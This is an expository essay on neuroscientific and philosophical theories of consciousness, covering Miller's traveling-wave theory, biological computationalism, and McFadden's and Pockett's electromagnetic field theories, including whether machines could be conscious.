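The 40 Hz rhythm that Llinás and Ribary recorded peaked at different times in different parts of the head. If the delay grows steadily with distance, the peaks move across the cortex, and the rhythm is a traveling wave. Nothing material has to travel with it, just as a wave can go round a stadium while the spectators only stand up and sit down. According to a theory newer than Llinás's, the movement of traveling waves is part of how the brain computes, and consciousness arises when they organize the whole cortex.

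Many neuroscientists now suspect that these waves have a function, though the field used to treat them as little more than a sign that the brain was running. Quanta Magazine's *Surprisingly Complex Waves Reveal the Brain’s Inner Workings* (2026) describes this change. Researchers have found waves that spread from a point, waves that converge on one, and spirals. In *Analog Cognition and Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Earl Miller and his MIT colleagues Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy make one of the boldest proposals about what the waves do.

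### Waves as stencils

Their theory starts from the fact that many neurons in the cortex respond to several unrelated things, a property called mixed selectivity, so each belongs to many networks at once. This is especially true in the prefrontal cortex, which helps keep behavior in line with a person's goals. Miller compares these neurons to "utility players on a baseball team" in an interview, *How Does the Brain Control Itself?* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026). Something has to determine which network is active at a given moment, and rewiring the synapses would be too slow, because people can switch tasks in a fraction of a second.

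In Miller's account, synapses store memories and goals, and when the circuits that hold them fire together, they produce fairly slow waves in the alpha and beta bands, at roughly 10 to 35 Hz. Gamma waves carry incoming sensory information. Strong beta waves suppress gamma waves, which can rise when beta weakens. According to the Picower Institute, where Miller works, this would explain how a diner recalls the day's specials. The cortex lowers its beta power, and gamma activity retrieves the list.

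In 2023 Mikael Lundqvist, Miller and colleagues added a spatial element and called the result spatial computing. The pattern of strong and weak beta across the cortex works like a stencil, letting neurons express sensory information only where beta is weak. Suppose someone has to remember a circle followed by a square, and two patches of cortex each contain some neurons for circles and some for squares. When the circle appears, beta is weak only in the left patch, so only the circle neurons there become active. When the square appears, beta is weak only in the right patch, so the square neurons there become active. The location of the activity therefore encodes the order of the items. If a triangle comes first next time, the same two beta patterns will work, and the brain needn't learn anything new about triangles.

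Closer To Truth's *Miller's Brain Waves' Analog Organization of Cortex* describes a test of this idea, published in 2025 by Zhen Chen, Brincat and Miller. The alpha and beta patterns changed with the task, and neurons expressed less sensory information where these waves were strong. When subjects mistook one task condition for another, the waves reflected the mistake, so they followed the subjects' interpretation and not just the cues. This does not show that the waves caused the interpretation.

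In another experiment, Tamal Batabyal, Brincat and Miller distracted subjects who were holding something in memory and tracked the combined firing of the recorded neurons. They represented this firing as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. After the distraction, the point circled back toward its earlier position. The circle was more complete when the subject went on to answer correctly, and it corresponded to waves traveling across the surface of the prefrontal cortex.

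### Arithmetic with waves

Switches could also open and close patches of cortex, so Miller's more distinctive claim is that the waves compute where they meet. A digital computer works on binary numbers step by step, whereas an analog computer uses one physical quantity to stand for another, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for the temperature. Such quantities usually vary continuously, although Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that continuity is not the essential feature.

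Take two waves with the same frequency and the same amplitude A, one of which lags the other by a phase difference φ. Their sum is

A cos(ωt) + A cos(ωt − φ) = 2A cos(φ/2) cos(ωt − φ/2)

where ωt is the phase of the leading wave at time t. The sum is a wave of the same frequency, and its amplitude depends only on A and φ. With A equal to 1, the heights over one cycle are as follows.

| Phase difference | At the start | After a quarter cycle | After half a cycle | After three quarters | Amplitude of the sum |
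|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 180 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the waves are 90 degrees apart, their sum peaks an eighth of the way through the cycle, when each wave is at 0.71. Other phase differences give the values in between. In a 2025 lecture, Miller said that two waves can represent any value between minus and plus the sum of their amplitudes in this way. Because an amplitude is never below zero, the negative values require something to read the height of the combined wave at a set moment.

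Traveling waves can do many such sums at once, one at each point. If two waves of amplitude 1 meet head on, the combined amplitude is 2 where they are in phase. An eighth of a wavelength away, they are 90 degrees apart and the amplitude is 1.41, and at a quarter of a wavelength they cancel. Miller says digital computers, by contrast, have to solve a long equation one step at a time. This is too simple, since graphics processors perform thousands of operations at once. He also argues that analog computing saves energy, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

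For the adding of waves to count as computation, the waves have to stand for something, and some part of the brain has to use the result. Ripples on a pond also add up, but we don't consider that computation. We also don't know how closely waves of neural activity follow simple addition. Voltages in the fluid outside neurons approximately add, but a tiny extra input may make a neuron fire if it is close to its threshold and not if it is far from it.

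Some indirect support comes from *Spatially distributed computation in cortical circuits*, which describes a model of visual cortex in which stimulating one point sets off a wave with excitatory and inhibitory parts. Waves from several points interfere, and the interference determines which patterns the circuit responds to best. The model accounts for some odd features of primate vision, and the researchers compared it with human perception and with recordings from neurons in other primates. They did not observe the cortex adding the waves and using the result. Miller accepts that direct evidence is still missing, and the Picower Institute quotes him as saying his group will be "looking for signatures of analog computation in brain wave patterns".

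### When the waves unify the cortex

Most of this computation would be unconscious, and Miller calls consciousness the tip of the iceberg of cognition. A person's brain can monitor her surroundings without her noticing, until she becomes aware of a clap of thunder and thinks of going back for a raincoat. On his account, the same kind of process operates before and after the thunder, but consciousness arises when the wave patterns become "large enough to unify cortex". In the 2026 article, he and his colleagues write that the cortex is then in an "organized, globally integrated state".

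The theory requires waves to be organized because size alone would give the wrong answer in some cases. According to *Complexity of cortical wave patterns of the wake mouse cortex*, waves that cross the entire cortex dominate in anesthetized mice, whereas waking brings more complex local patterns. The theory therefore needs a measure of organization on which the waking pattern scores higher. Miller's main evidence for a link with consciousness also comes from anesthesia. Three drugs that act on different molecules all disrupt the waves.

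Miller offers this more as an addition to other theories than as a rival. Global workspace theory, for example, already requires distant parts of the cortex to exchange information, and he proposes how the brain arranges that exchange. This makes the waves a mechanism of consciousness. He and his colleagues say that consciousness "emerges" from the waves, which is a weaker claim than that an experience is a wave pattern.

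### Waves from wiring and delays

In July 2026 Lyle Muller, Alexandra Busch, Zachary Davis and John Reynolds published a review in *Neuron* that also gives traveling waves an important role in computation. They explain the waves through ordinary connections between neurons. Long fibers carry signals sideways through the cortex, so when a group of neurons becomes more active, the effect reaches nearby cells before distant ones and spreads outward as a wave. Davis, Benigno and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous traveling waves naturally emerge from horizontal fiber time delays*, built a large computer model with realistic signal delays, and waves appeared in it without any outside stimulus.

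Only a few neurons need to fire as such a wave passes. The rest become slightly more or less excitable, which changes how they respond to the next input. *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (2024) explains how these waves could preserve information about time. A flash of light sets off an expanding ring of activity on the cortex's map of the visual field. The center of the ring shows where the flash was, and its radius shows how long ago it happened. If the wave moves at 0.2 meters per second, a radius of 4 millimeters means the flash happened 20 milliseconds ago.

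According to the Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026), the review proposes that the waves adjust perception from moment to moment, turn recent input into an internal representation, make short-term predictions, and store and replay sequences of events. Reynolds's laboratory had earlier found that waves in awake animals correlated with whether the animal perceived an object in front of it. Benigno, Budzinski and colleagues (2023) modeled prediction in *Waves traveling over a map of visual space can ignite short-term predictions* by training a simulated network on movies of natural scenes. After a few frames, waves in the network predicted many of the frames that followed.

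These waves function in software. Reynolds compares the brain's use of them to the way a large language model learns the statistical structure of text. Miller agrees that waves begin with neurons firing in circuits, but he thinks they can then grow and influence the neurons through their electric field, an effect called ephaptic coupling. A program that reproduces the brain's wiring and delays will also reproduce what the waves do, unless the field contributes something, in which case the program has to calculate the field as well.

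There is good evidence that wiring explains some traveling waves, but it may not explain all of them. The University of Washington's *Studies trace coordination of rotating brain waves* reports that in mice, the neurons that generate spiral waves have fibers arranged in a circle, matching the wave's path. Dugué and Chavane (2025) argue in *Traveling waves across scales* that waves within one area and waves across the whole brain can look alike but have different causes, and Miller's account of consciousness depends on the whole-brain waves.

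### Godfrey-Smith on large-scale rhythms

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has a related view that does not require waves to do arithmetic. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. In the first, neurons fire and make other neurons more or less likely to fire. A computer's hardware can have something like this network of influences. The second consists of slower, more diffuse rhythms, in which ions move back and forth across cell membranes over large parts of the brain. He thinks experience depends on both, and he named this approach the "neural dynamics of subjectivity" in his 2024 article *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*.

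He takes seriously the objection that brain rhythms matter no more than the hum of an old computer. Pendulum clocks also fall into step with each other, and nervous systems may simply be prone to oscillate. He replies that flies, bees and octopuses, which are only distantly related to humans, also have brain rhythms, and that these change with sleep, anesthesia and attention, as they do in people.

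In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from beta oscillations which object a fly was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make it attend to an object it would normally find less interesting, the beta oscillations changed too. Godfrey-Smith admits that it would be more convincing to change the oscillations and see attention follow. He mentions human studies in which electrical stimulation of the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronous and improved memory, but better memory is not the same as a change in experience. The hum of a computer could also vary with its task. Jellyfish-like animals have simple rhythms too and are probably not conscious, so a rhythm alone can't be enough for consciousness.

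He also offers an argument, which he calls speculative, from what experience is like. At any moment, a person's mood, energy, background sounds and bodily sensations all affect a single experience, much as many influences affect the brain's ongoing rhythms at once. This similarity makes the rhythms a plausible place to look for the basis of experience, though a digital system could also combine many influences into one state.

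Godfrey-Smith is close to functionalism in that he doesn't hold that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness only because of what they are made of. But he counts a brain's rhythms among the things it does, and he says that a computer that calculates a rhythm only models it. His view is therefore substrate-bound, but it doesn't require living tissue. A conscious machine would need parts whose sizes and shapes affect its rhythms, and something like cell membranes at the nodes of its network. He knows of no such hardware today.

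In Muller's models, interactions between cells are enough to produce large-scale waves. If the same is true of the large-scale rhythms Godfrey-Smith has in mind, his two kinds of activity are harder to separate. He says that these rhythms are more than cell-to-cell interactions seen from a distance, but concedes that their physical basis is controversial.

### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that consciousness depends on computation, but they think the brain's computation cannot be separated from its physics. They set out this view, biological computationalism, in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), they call it "a third path" between computational functionalism and biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the distinctive properties of living things.

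They give two main differences between brains and digital computers. One is that the brain mixes discrete and continuous processes. A spike either happens or doesn't, but it depends on voltages, ion flows and electric fields that vary smoothly. Some neurons never spike and pass on graded voltages instead.

The other is what they call scale inseparability. The next step of a computer program depends on whether a bit is 0 or 1, not on small differences in the voltage that stores it, so engineers can change the transistors and keep the program. The brain has no such clean division between program and hardware. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* gives their example of protein kinase A, an enzyme inside neurons. Its activity builds up gradually, like a running total of evidence, until it triggers a sudden change in the whole network. A description of the spikes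 alone would leave out the cause of that change. The network also affects the molecules. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in the brain "the substrate is the algorithm", and they think evolution produced this arrangement because it saves energy.

Their examples are a good reason to doubt that a program that tracks only spikes captures everything the brain computes, but a more detailed program could include the enzyme, the graded voltages and the fields. They object that a digital simulation treats each scale as a separate mathematical object and so lacks the real dependence between scales. But the equations for each scale can contain terms from the others, as they do in weather models. The simulation still lacks the physical dependence itself, but that matters only if experience requires it. The energy argument doesn't show that it does either, since it explains how brains came to be as they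 are, not what consciousness needs.

Milinkovic and Aru say that a conventional chip can't perform the right computation for experience, not that the computation would be insufficient. The practical result is the same as on a substrate-bound theory, and SciTechDaily's *The Brain’s Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* describes the resulting search as one for "the right kind of computing matter". That matter could be artificial, and Milinkovic and Aru suggest devices that imitate biology by combining continuous and discrete processes, with a memory that depends on their own physical history.

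### Whether the waves have to be real

Miller, Brincat and Roy are less committed to any particular material, writing that consciousness depends "less on specific receptors or cell types" than on the large-scale organization of the waves. If they are right, a machine with no living cells but the right waves could be conscious. Simple oscillating hardware already exists, and *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025) describes one example. Under Miller's theory, oscillation alone would not make that device conscious, because the waves would also have to unify a large system. The evidence for the claim about receptors comes only from drugs that disrupt the waves of living brains by different molecular routes, so it can't show that similar waves in electronics would produce experience.

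The theory's implications are less clear for a conventional chip that only simulates the waves. Miller and his colleagues mostly argue that waves are a fast and efficient way to coordinate neurons, and they call electric fields a "low-overhead substrate". This suggests that less efficient ways exist, and a digital computer might achieve the same coordination with more energy. Asked about AI consciousness in 2026, Miller said "Maybe", and added that people would first have to define consciousness. He also said that AI only responds to inputs, while the brain is always active, but this is a difference in organization, and a program can also run continuously. The theory would be substrate-bound only if Miller added that the waves must physically occur in the machine, and their efficiency is no reason to think so.

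## McFadden's electromagnetic field theory

Miller's argument from efficiency leaves open whether experience requires physical brain waves. Johnjoe McFadden, a biologist at the University of Surrey, argues that it requires the brain's physical electromagnetic field. According to his conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory, conscious experience is information in that field that also affects what the brain does. He thinks nothing else in the brain can hold many pieces of information together at a single moment.

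The idea of the mind as a field predates McFadden's theory, as he recounts in his 2006 chapter *The CEMI Field Theory*. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who studied how people perceive wholes, thought that fields in the brain had the same shape as the objects a person perceives. The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet later proposed a unifying mental field, but they did not identify it with any field known to physics. McFadden identified it with the ordinary electromagnetic field that EEG records in the last chapter of his book *Quantum Evolution* (2000).

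### From unity to a field

*Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. McFadden begins by claiming that experience is integrated information. When someone reads Shakespeare's line "Love is a smoke made with the fume of sighs", an emotion, a vapor, a smell and a sound form a single thought. A child who sees a rope caught in a bicycle wheel grasps the problem and its solution together. McFadden follows Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in defining information as a correlation between the states of a sender and a receiver.

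McFadden (2013), in a paper also called *The CEMI Field Theory*, extends the claim to meaning. One of his examples is the impossible triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. Each corner looks normal, and only the whole figure is impossible. But separate neurons respond to the lines and corners, and even a neuron that fired only at triangles would carry no information beyond its firing rate.

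Some philosophers and psychologists reply that the unity of experience is partly an illusion, because people take in much less of a scene than they think. McFadden (2002), in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, accepts that a person can attend to only five or six objects at once, but he thinks the binding problem remains because each object still has many features.

McFadden next draws on the physicist Rolf Landauer's claim that information is physical, existing only as the state of some physical thing, such as a voltage or a molecule. McFadden infers that integrated information must be the state of a physically integrated thing, and that this thing must have effects as a whole. A critic could accept Landauer's claim but reject the inference, because a process spread over many places and moments is also physical.

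McFadden argues that neither computers nor networks of neurons contain such a thing. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and the library and then asks where the university is. The university turns application forms and exam results into offers of places, but no single object contains all this information at once. Instead, one office passes a result to the next. McFadden calls this integration in time, and he thinks neurons also integrate information this way.

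McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, supports the point by imagining two separate neural networks, one that recognizes green things and one that recognizes round things. A wire then connects them so that together they recognize things that are both green and round. If such networks had experiences, the wire would have to turn an experience of green and an experience of roundness into the experience of a green, round apple. But the wire carries only a single binary digit, which can't describe greenness or roundness.

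A field, by contrast, simultaneously combines contributions from many sources at every point. A person's weight, for example, depends on a gravitational field that combines the pull of every part of the Earth without any calculation. Similarly, the electromagnetic field at a point in the brain depends on the activity of many neurons. McFadden calls this integration in space.

McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, arrives at the electromagnetic field by ruling out the other fields known to physics. The two nuclear forces do not reach from one atom to the next. Gravity reaches far enough, but thinking doesn't move mass around the brain, and as far as anyone knows the brain's gravity does not influence its neurons.

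So far the argument shows at most where the brain holds integrated information. To explain experience, McFadden adopts Chalmers's suggestion that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. On this view, experience is what the information in the field feels like from the inside. McFadden adds that no time passes for a photon, so from the field's point of view all its information is in one place. This is better read as a metaphor than as physics, because in relativity a photon has no point of view.

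### An AND gate in wires and in a field

McFadden illustrates the difference between the two kinds of integration with an AND gate, a basic component of computers that outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. In the wired version, two signals arrive at the same moment and the output appears slightly later. In the field version, each input is a transmitter that oscillates for a 1 and stays still for a 0. A receiver in the surrounding space gives a signal only if both transmitters are oscillating.

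Suppose each transmitter adds 1 to the strength of the field at the receiver, and the receiver responds to any strength above 1.5.

| Input A | Input B | Output of the wired gate, a moment later | Field strength at the receiver | Output of the field gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The wired gate discards information. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two inputs together carry 2 bits, but the output carries only about 0.81 bits on average, because a 0 can result from three different pairs of inputs. The inputs may also have changed by the time the output appears. For example, a computer that recognizes a photograph of Jennifer Aniston may already be receiving the next photograph when its last gate produces the answer. McFadden concludes that no physical state of the gate ever corresponds to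 the integrated information.

In the field version, the inputs and the output exist at the same time, and the receiver can be anywhere within range, as a phone can pick up a Wi-Fi signal anywhere in a house. McFadden calls this an algorithm in space rather than in time. He thinks combinations of transmitters and receivers could carry out any algorithm, including one that recognizes Jennifer Aniston. He also thinks conscious thoughts are algorithms of this kind. He says the information is present at every point of the field, though in the table the strength at the receiver is 1 whichever transmitter is on, so the strength doesn't identify the transmitter.

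The field gate works only if the transmitters oscillate together. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the combined amplitude is 1.41, as it was for Miller's waves, and the receiver does not respond. McFadden therefore predicts that conscious information depends on neurons that fire in synchrony.

McFadden regards this as a major advantage over other theories. In his view, neurons that communicate only through synapses deliver the same information whether or not they fire together, so synchrony should make no difference. This goes too far, since Crick and Koch had already explained that spikes arriving together affect a receiving neuron more strongly than scattered ones. McFadden replies that unconscious processing could use such coincidences just as well. That may be true, but it shows only that something else must link synchrony to consciousness, and this might or might not be a field.

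### The loop between neurons and the field

Each neuron in the brain is both a transmitter and a receiver. Its membrane currents contribute to the brain's electromagnetic field, which slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of other neurons. Those membranes contain voltage-gated ion channels, proteins that open when the voltage changes, and if enough of them open, the neuron fires. Its currents then alter the field, which affects other neurons again.

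A single neuron has little influence through this loop. Using a model of pyramidal cells by Edward Vigmond and colleagues, McFadden estimated that a firing neuron's effect exceeds the random fluctuations that heat causes in a membrane, about 13 microvolts, up to a distance of 73 to 77 micrometers. He later rounded this to 80. A flat layer of cortex has about 10,000 neurons per square millimeter, so a circle of that radius, which covers 0.02 square millimeters, contains about 200 neurons.

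This is a rough figure. It leaves out the neurons above and below the plane, although in 2020 McFadden gave 200 neurons as a maximum. He also compared a voltage inside the receiving cell with noise across its membrane, and conceded that he could not convert one directly into the other. He thinks the true reach is probably greater. But even a reach of several times 80 micrometers would be very short compared with the distances between the brain areas that process color, motion and sound.

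Synchrony makes the field much stronger, as in the earlier example of 10,000 sources, and allows a signal to travel. A synchronized group can draw neighboring neurons into its rhythm, and nerve fibers can carry that rhythm to a distant region, where other neurons produce a field in step with it. McFadden says that without such chains of synchronized neurons, signals in the field act only locally. The theory therefore relies on ordinary wiring to spread conscious information across the brain.

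The effect on a receiving neuron is small too. A typical neuron needs a change of tens of millivolts to go from rest to firing. McFadden estimates that the field changes the membrane voltage by about one millivolt at most, so the field can affect only neurons that are already close to firing. Membrane voltages range over about 130 millivolts, so if neurons were spread evenly over that range, fewer than one in a hundred would be within a millivolt of the threshold. McFadden calls this a very crude estimate.

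The loop could still produce sudden effects. When only a few neurons are synchronized, their field is too weak to synchronize others. Once enough neurons are synchronized, their field makes more neurons fire in step, which strengthens the field further. McFadden suggests that this explains why a stimulus often enters consciousness all at once, with a burst of activity across the brain that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls ignition.

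McFadden identifies the output of the loop with conscious will. *The Electromagnetic Will* (McFadden, 2021) describes three neurons whose signals eventually lead to a movement. During an involuntary action, such as the precise movements of the lips and tongue in speech, each neuron responds only to its own synapses. During a voluntary action, such as choosing which word to say, the field gives each neuron an extra input, which might push two of them toward firing and the third away from it. McFadden thinks people experience this push as their own will. The push has physical causes, like anything else in the brain, so the will is not free in the sense of being uncaused.

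McFadden thinks the field mostly acts on neurons in the cortex that initiate speech and other actions, or that store memories a person may later report, so it does not have to act on the motor neurons that control muscles. He also answers an objection based on Libet's experiments, in which an electrical signal called the readiness potential began up to half a second before people became aware of an intention to move. In McFadden's account, the field is at first too weak to influence neurons, and people become aware of the intention when the field is strong enough to do so. He has no measurement of when this happens, so the experiments are compatible with the theory but do not support it.

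### Conscious and unconscious processing

Most brain activity is unconscious, and complexity does not seem to determine which activity becomes conscious. A driver can steer through traffic while thinking about something else, even though steering requires a great deal of visual processing. If a child runs into the road, the driver immediately becomes aware of the child, the road and the movements of driving. McFadden explains this by how sensitive the neurons that control driving are to the brain's electromagnetic field. During routine driving, these neurons are far from the firing threshold or well past it, so the field does not affect whether they fire. Seeing the child makes other neurons fire in synchrony, which strengthens the field. Seeing the child may also bring some of the neurons that control driving close enough to their threshold to respond to the field.

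Natural selection could have produced this division. The brain's electromagnetic field would sometimes have helped an animal, for example by rapidly combining information from many neurons, and sometimes have interfered with normal processing. Evolution would then have made some circuits more sensitive to the field and others less so. McFadden identifies the sensitive system with the conscious mind and the insensitive one with the unconscious mind.

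On this account, the brain must discard nearly all the information in its electromagnetic field. McFadden estimates that about a trillion bits per second pass through the field, compared with about 40 bits per second in conscious thought. If one neuron in a hundred responds to the field, 10 billion bits per second remain, which is 250 million times the rate of conscious thought. Most of the selection would have to happen between those neurons and the person's actions, and McFadden does not describe how.

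McFadden also uses "consciousness" more narrowly than many philosophers do. In the same 2002 paper, he suggests that all information comes with some awareness. A particle has minimal awareness, while a complex field can be aware of a whole face or word, which he calls field awareness. He reserves "consciousness" for field awareness that can influence action. But if field awareness already feels like something, the fields that accompany routine driving may also involve experience that the driver can't report. The influence on action would then explain which experiences people can talk about, but not why a field feels like anything.

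The cerebellum is a useful test case because it has more than half of the brain's neurons but does not seem to contribute to consciousness. McFadden concludes from its weak EEG and MEG signals that it does not broadcast its information into the brain's global field. The signals may be weak because the currents in its tight folds cancel, or because its neurons do not fire in phase. However, electrodes inside the cerebellum record local fields of normal strength. To exclude these fields from consciousness, the theory has to require that a conscious field extend over a large part of the brain.

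### One conscious task at a time

People can whistle while riding a bicycle but can't read a book while holding a conversation. McFadden argues that unconscious tasks can run side by side in separate circuits, but conscious tasks interfere with each other because they share the brain's single electromagnetic field. He compares this to the interfering waves from two stones thrown into a pond.

The comparison with ripples only partly helps to explain why conscious tasks interfere. Ripples add up where they meet but then continue unchanged, and a brain could in principle run two tasks in regions too far apart for their fields to overlap much. Interference would cause trouble only if both tasks needed the same receiving neurons, and a theory based on circuits can explain that kind of conflict without a field. McFadden says he knows of no neuronal theory that explains why conscious tasks interfere,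 but global workspace theory, as he described it in 2023, offers an explanation, which is that neural networks compete for a workspace of limited capacity.

### Learning, seizures and toasters

Learning the piano takes conscious effort, but a practiced pianist can play a familiar tune while singing. In McFadden's account, the brain's electromagnetic field at first gives small pushes that help the right neurons fire at the right time. The connections between these neurons are Hebbian, meaning they strengthen when the neurons they connect fire together. With practice, they become strong enough to produce the movements without the field, which may then even get in the way. This would explain why thinking about a well-learned movement can spoil it. However, repetition could also strengthen synapses without a field, so although the theory gives consciousness a role in learning, it does not show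 that learning requires consciousness.

Epileptic seizures are as much a problem for McFadden as for Ward and Guevara, since patients lose consciousness while the field is strong. In absence seizures, for instance, the EEG shows a strong, regular rhythm at 2 to 4 Hz. McFadden replies that such a rhythm carries almost no information, so it can't encode a thought. He had said in 2002 that the field probably carries the most information when many small groups of neurons are each synchronized internally.

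Field strength therefore can't make activity conscious, at least not by itself. Yet in 2020 McFadden claimed that his theory had an advantage over its rivals because it relied on a measurable quantity, the strength of field disturbances that can influence neurons, rather than an arbitrary threshold. He also explains the pain of a stubbed toe as a strong but probably simple disturbance, and a seizure produces a strong, simple disturbance too. He could reply that the toe's signal corresponds to something outside the brain while the seizure's rhythm does not, but he doesn't specify the minimum amount of information a conscious field must carry.

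McFadden holds that not all electromagnetic fields are conscious, just as most matter is not alive even though all living things are made of matter. In his view, a conscious field must be complex enough to encode complex computations and must have the causal power to communicate thoughts to another conscious being. A toaster, for example, has an electromagnetic field that meets neither condition.

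### Thirteen predictions

McFadden listed eight predictions in 2002 and had thirteen by 2021. In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, on his website, he writes that there is abundant evidence for numbers 1 to 8 and that numbers 8 to 13 remain untested, which puts number 8 in both groups. His evidence for several of the others is weaker than he suggests.

| Prediction | Status | Reason |
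|---|---|---|
| 1. Conscious states go with synchronous firing | Tested | Many studies report a correlation, but other theories can also accommodate it |
| 2. Conscious stimuli produce fields that influence neurons directing movement | Untested | Evoked EEG responses do not measure this influence |
| 3. Unconscious stimuli do not | Untested | In 2002 McFadden knew of no evidence about fields from unconscious areas such as the retina |
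| 4. More complex thought goes with a more complex field | Tested | EEG complexity rises in creative thinking and falls in deep sleep and coma |
| 5. Agents that disrupt the field's interaction with neurons cause unconsciousness | Partly tested | Anesthetics disrupt synchrony, but they have many other effects |
| 6. Memory goes with strong fields that alter synapses | Partly tested | Magnetic stimulation affects memory, but its field comes from outside |
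| 7. Everyday outside fields hardly disturb the brain's field | Tested | A power-line field of 1,000 volts per meter produces about 40 microvolts per meter inside the head |
| 8. Suitably shaped radio or microwave fields can strengthen or block a response | Untested | The experiment is possible in principle |
| 9. Alertness goes with conditions in which the field influences neurons most | Partly tested | Evoked responses are larger in alert people, but their size is only an indirect measure |
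| 10. The coupling between field and neurons grew as consciousness evolved | Untested | In 2002 McFadden knew of no relevant data |
| 11. Conventional computers will never be conscious | Vague | There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine |
| 12. Computers that compute through fields will be conscious | Vague | The same problem applies |
| 13. Consciousness has field-level dynamics | Vague | The prediction covers several different effects |

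The best-supported predictions distinguish least between theories. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on neurons can accept that synchrony matters, that complex thoughts involve complex activity, and that power lines do not affect thinking. A decisive experiment would remove the field's influence and leave the neurons otherwise unchanged. But McFadden notes that no drug can block a field the way it can block a neurotransmitter, because moving charges always produce a field. Researchers therefore mostly apply fields from outside, which can show that neurons respond to a field but not that the response is conscious.

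McFadden argues that different patterns of neural firing can produce the same overall field, just as different sets of waves can add up to the same wave. If experience is in the field, a person could not tell such patterns apart. This prediction would distinguish his theory from one based on neurons, but it would be hard to test. In tissue of uniform conductivity, the complete field determines the net current at every point, so the patterns could differ only in currents that cancel locally. An experimenter would have to produce such patterns in an awake person and ask whether the patterns feel the same.

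### What changed between 2002 and 2023

McFadden has kept his central claim but changed his definition. In 2002 he defined consciousness as the part of the information in the brain's electromagnetic field that reaches motor neurons. In 2023 he instead defined a conscious system as one that generates physically integrated information complex enough to encode thoughts. This information must also act back on the system to produce actions that report those thoughts and give the system agency. Complexity, which in 2002 was part of his account of awareness, is now an explicit condition for consciousness.

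McFadden has also become more concerned with limiting which things count as conscious. In 2002 he was willing to attribute minimal awareness to a single electron. By 2013 he was warning that a theory that treats all information as conscious no longer explains what is special about brains. In 2023 he criticized both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure, for implying that far too many things are conscious. Because electromagnetic fields are everywhere, his own theory avoids the same problem only through its added conditions about complexity and action.

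In 2020 McFadden contrasted algorithms in space with algorithms in time and described conventional computers as computing "solely through matter". In 2002, however, he had pointed out that electrons drift along a wire at about a millimeter per second while the signal travels at nearly the speed of light, and concluded that even a computer's signals are electromagnetic waves. The two statements are compatible only if what matters is whether the fields overlap and interact, not whether they carry the information. More recently, McFadden's *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* described the brain as a hybrid of a digital computer and a field computer.

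His explanation of split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have largely disconnected, has also changed. In 2020 he said the operation confines conscious information to each hemisphere. In 2023, however, he said the patients' consciousness stays unified because the brain still has a single field. That year he still described the field strength needed to influence a neuron as "currently unknown", and repeated his 2002 figure of 13 microvolts across the membrane as a likely minimum.

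## Other electromagnetic field theories

Hales and Ericson pointed out that nearly everything in a brain is electromagnetic, so a field theory of consciousness has to specify which property of the field matters. McFadden chose information that affects behavior. Poom describes other choices in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026). Some theorists identify experience with the field's spatial patterns, and others think every field has a trace of experience. Poom adds that most of these theorists don't specify which configurations of the field are conscious, which makes their theories hard to test.

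They also disagree about whether the field has any effects. Two descriptions of Sue Pockett's theory are not quite right on this point. Closer To Truth's *electromagnetic field overview* lists it among field theories, which it describes in general as giving the field influence over neurons. Sanfey (2023), in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, classifies consciousness in Pockett's theory as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects.

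### Pockett's spatial patterns

Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposes that conscious experiences are identical with certain spatial patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field, specifically in the local field potential inside the cortex. In her view, a field's three-dimensional shape makes it conscious, not its frequency. Poom, by contrast, suggests that slow rhythms provide the sense of an empty space around us and fast rhythms fill it with colors and sounds.

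Pockett also disagrees with McFadden about information. In *What are Conscious Sensations?*, Pockett (2023) argues that information is abstract, whereas a sensation is concrete. James Joyce's copy of Dante's *Inferno* carries information, but the copy itself is only paper and ink. The two positions are closer than they sound, because McFadden also thinks that information has to exist as some physical state. But if two fields with different shapes carried the same information, Pockett's theory would imply two different experiences, while McFadden's would allow a single one.

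Much of Pockett's early evidence came from Walter Freeman's recordings of animals smelling odors such as banana and sawdust. Each odor produced its own spatial pattern in the field. According to *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, the patterns changed when the animals learned to associate an odor with a reward, although the chemical stimulus was the same. The field therefore reflected more than which molecules had reached the nose. But this is a correlation, and the neurons that produced the field had presumably changed too.

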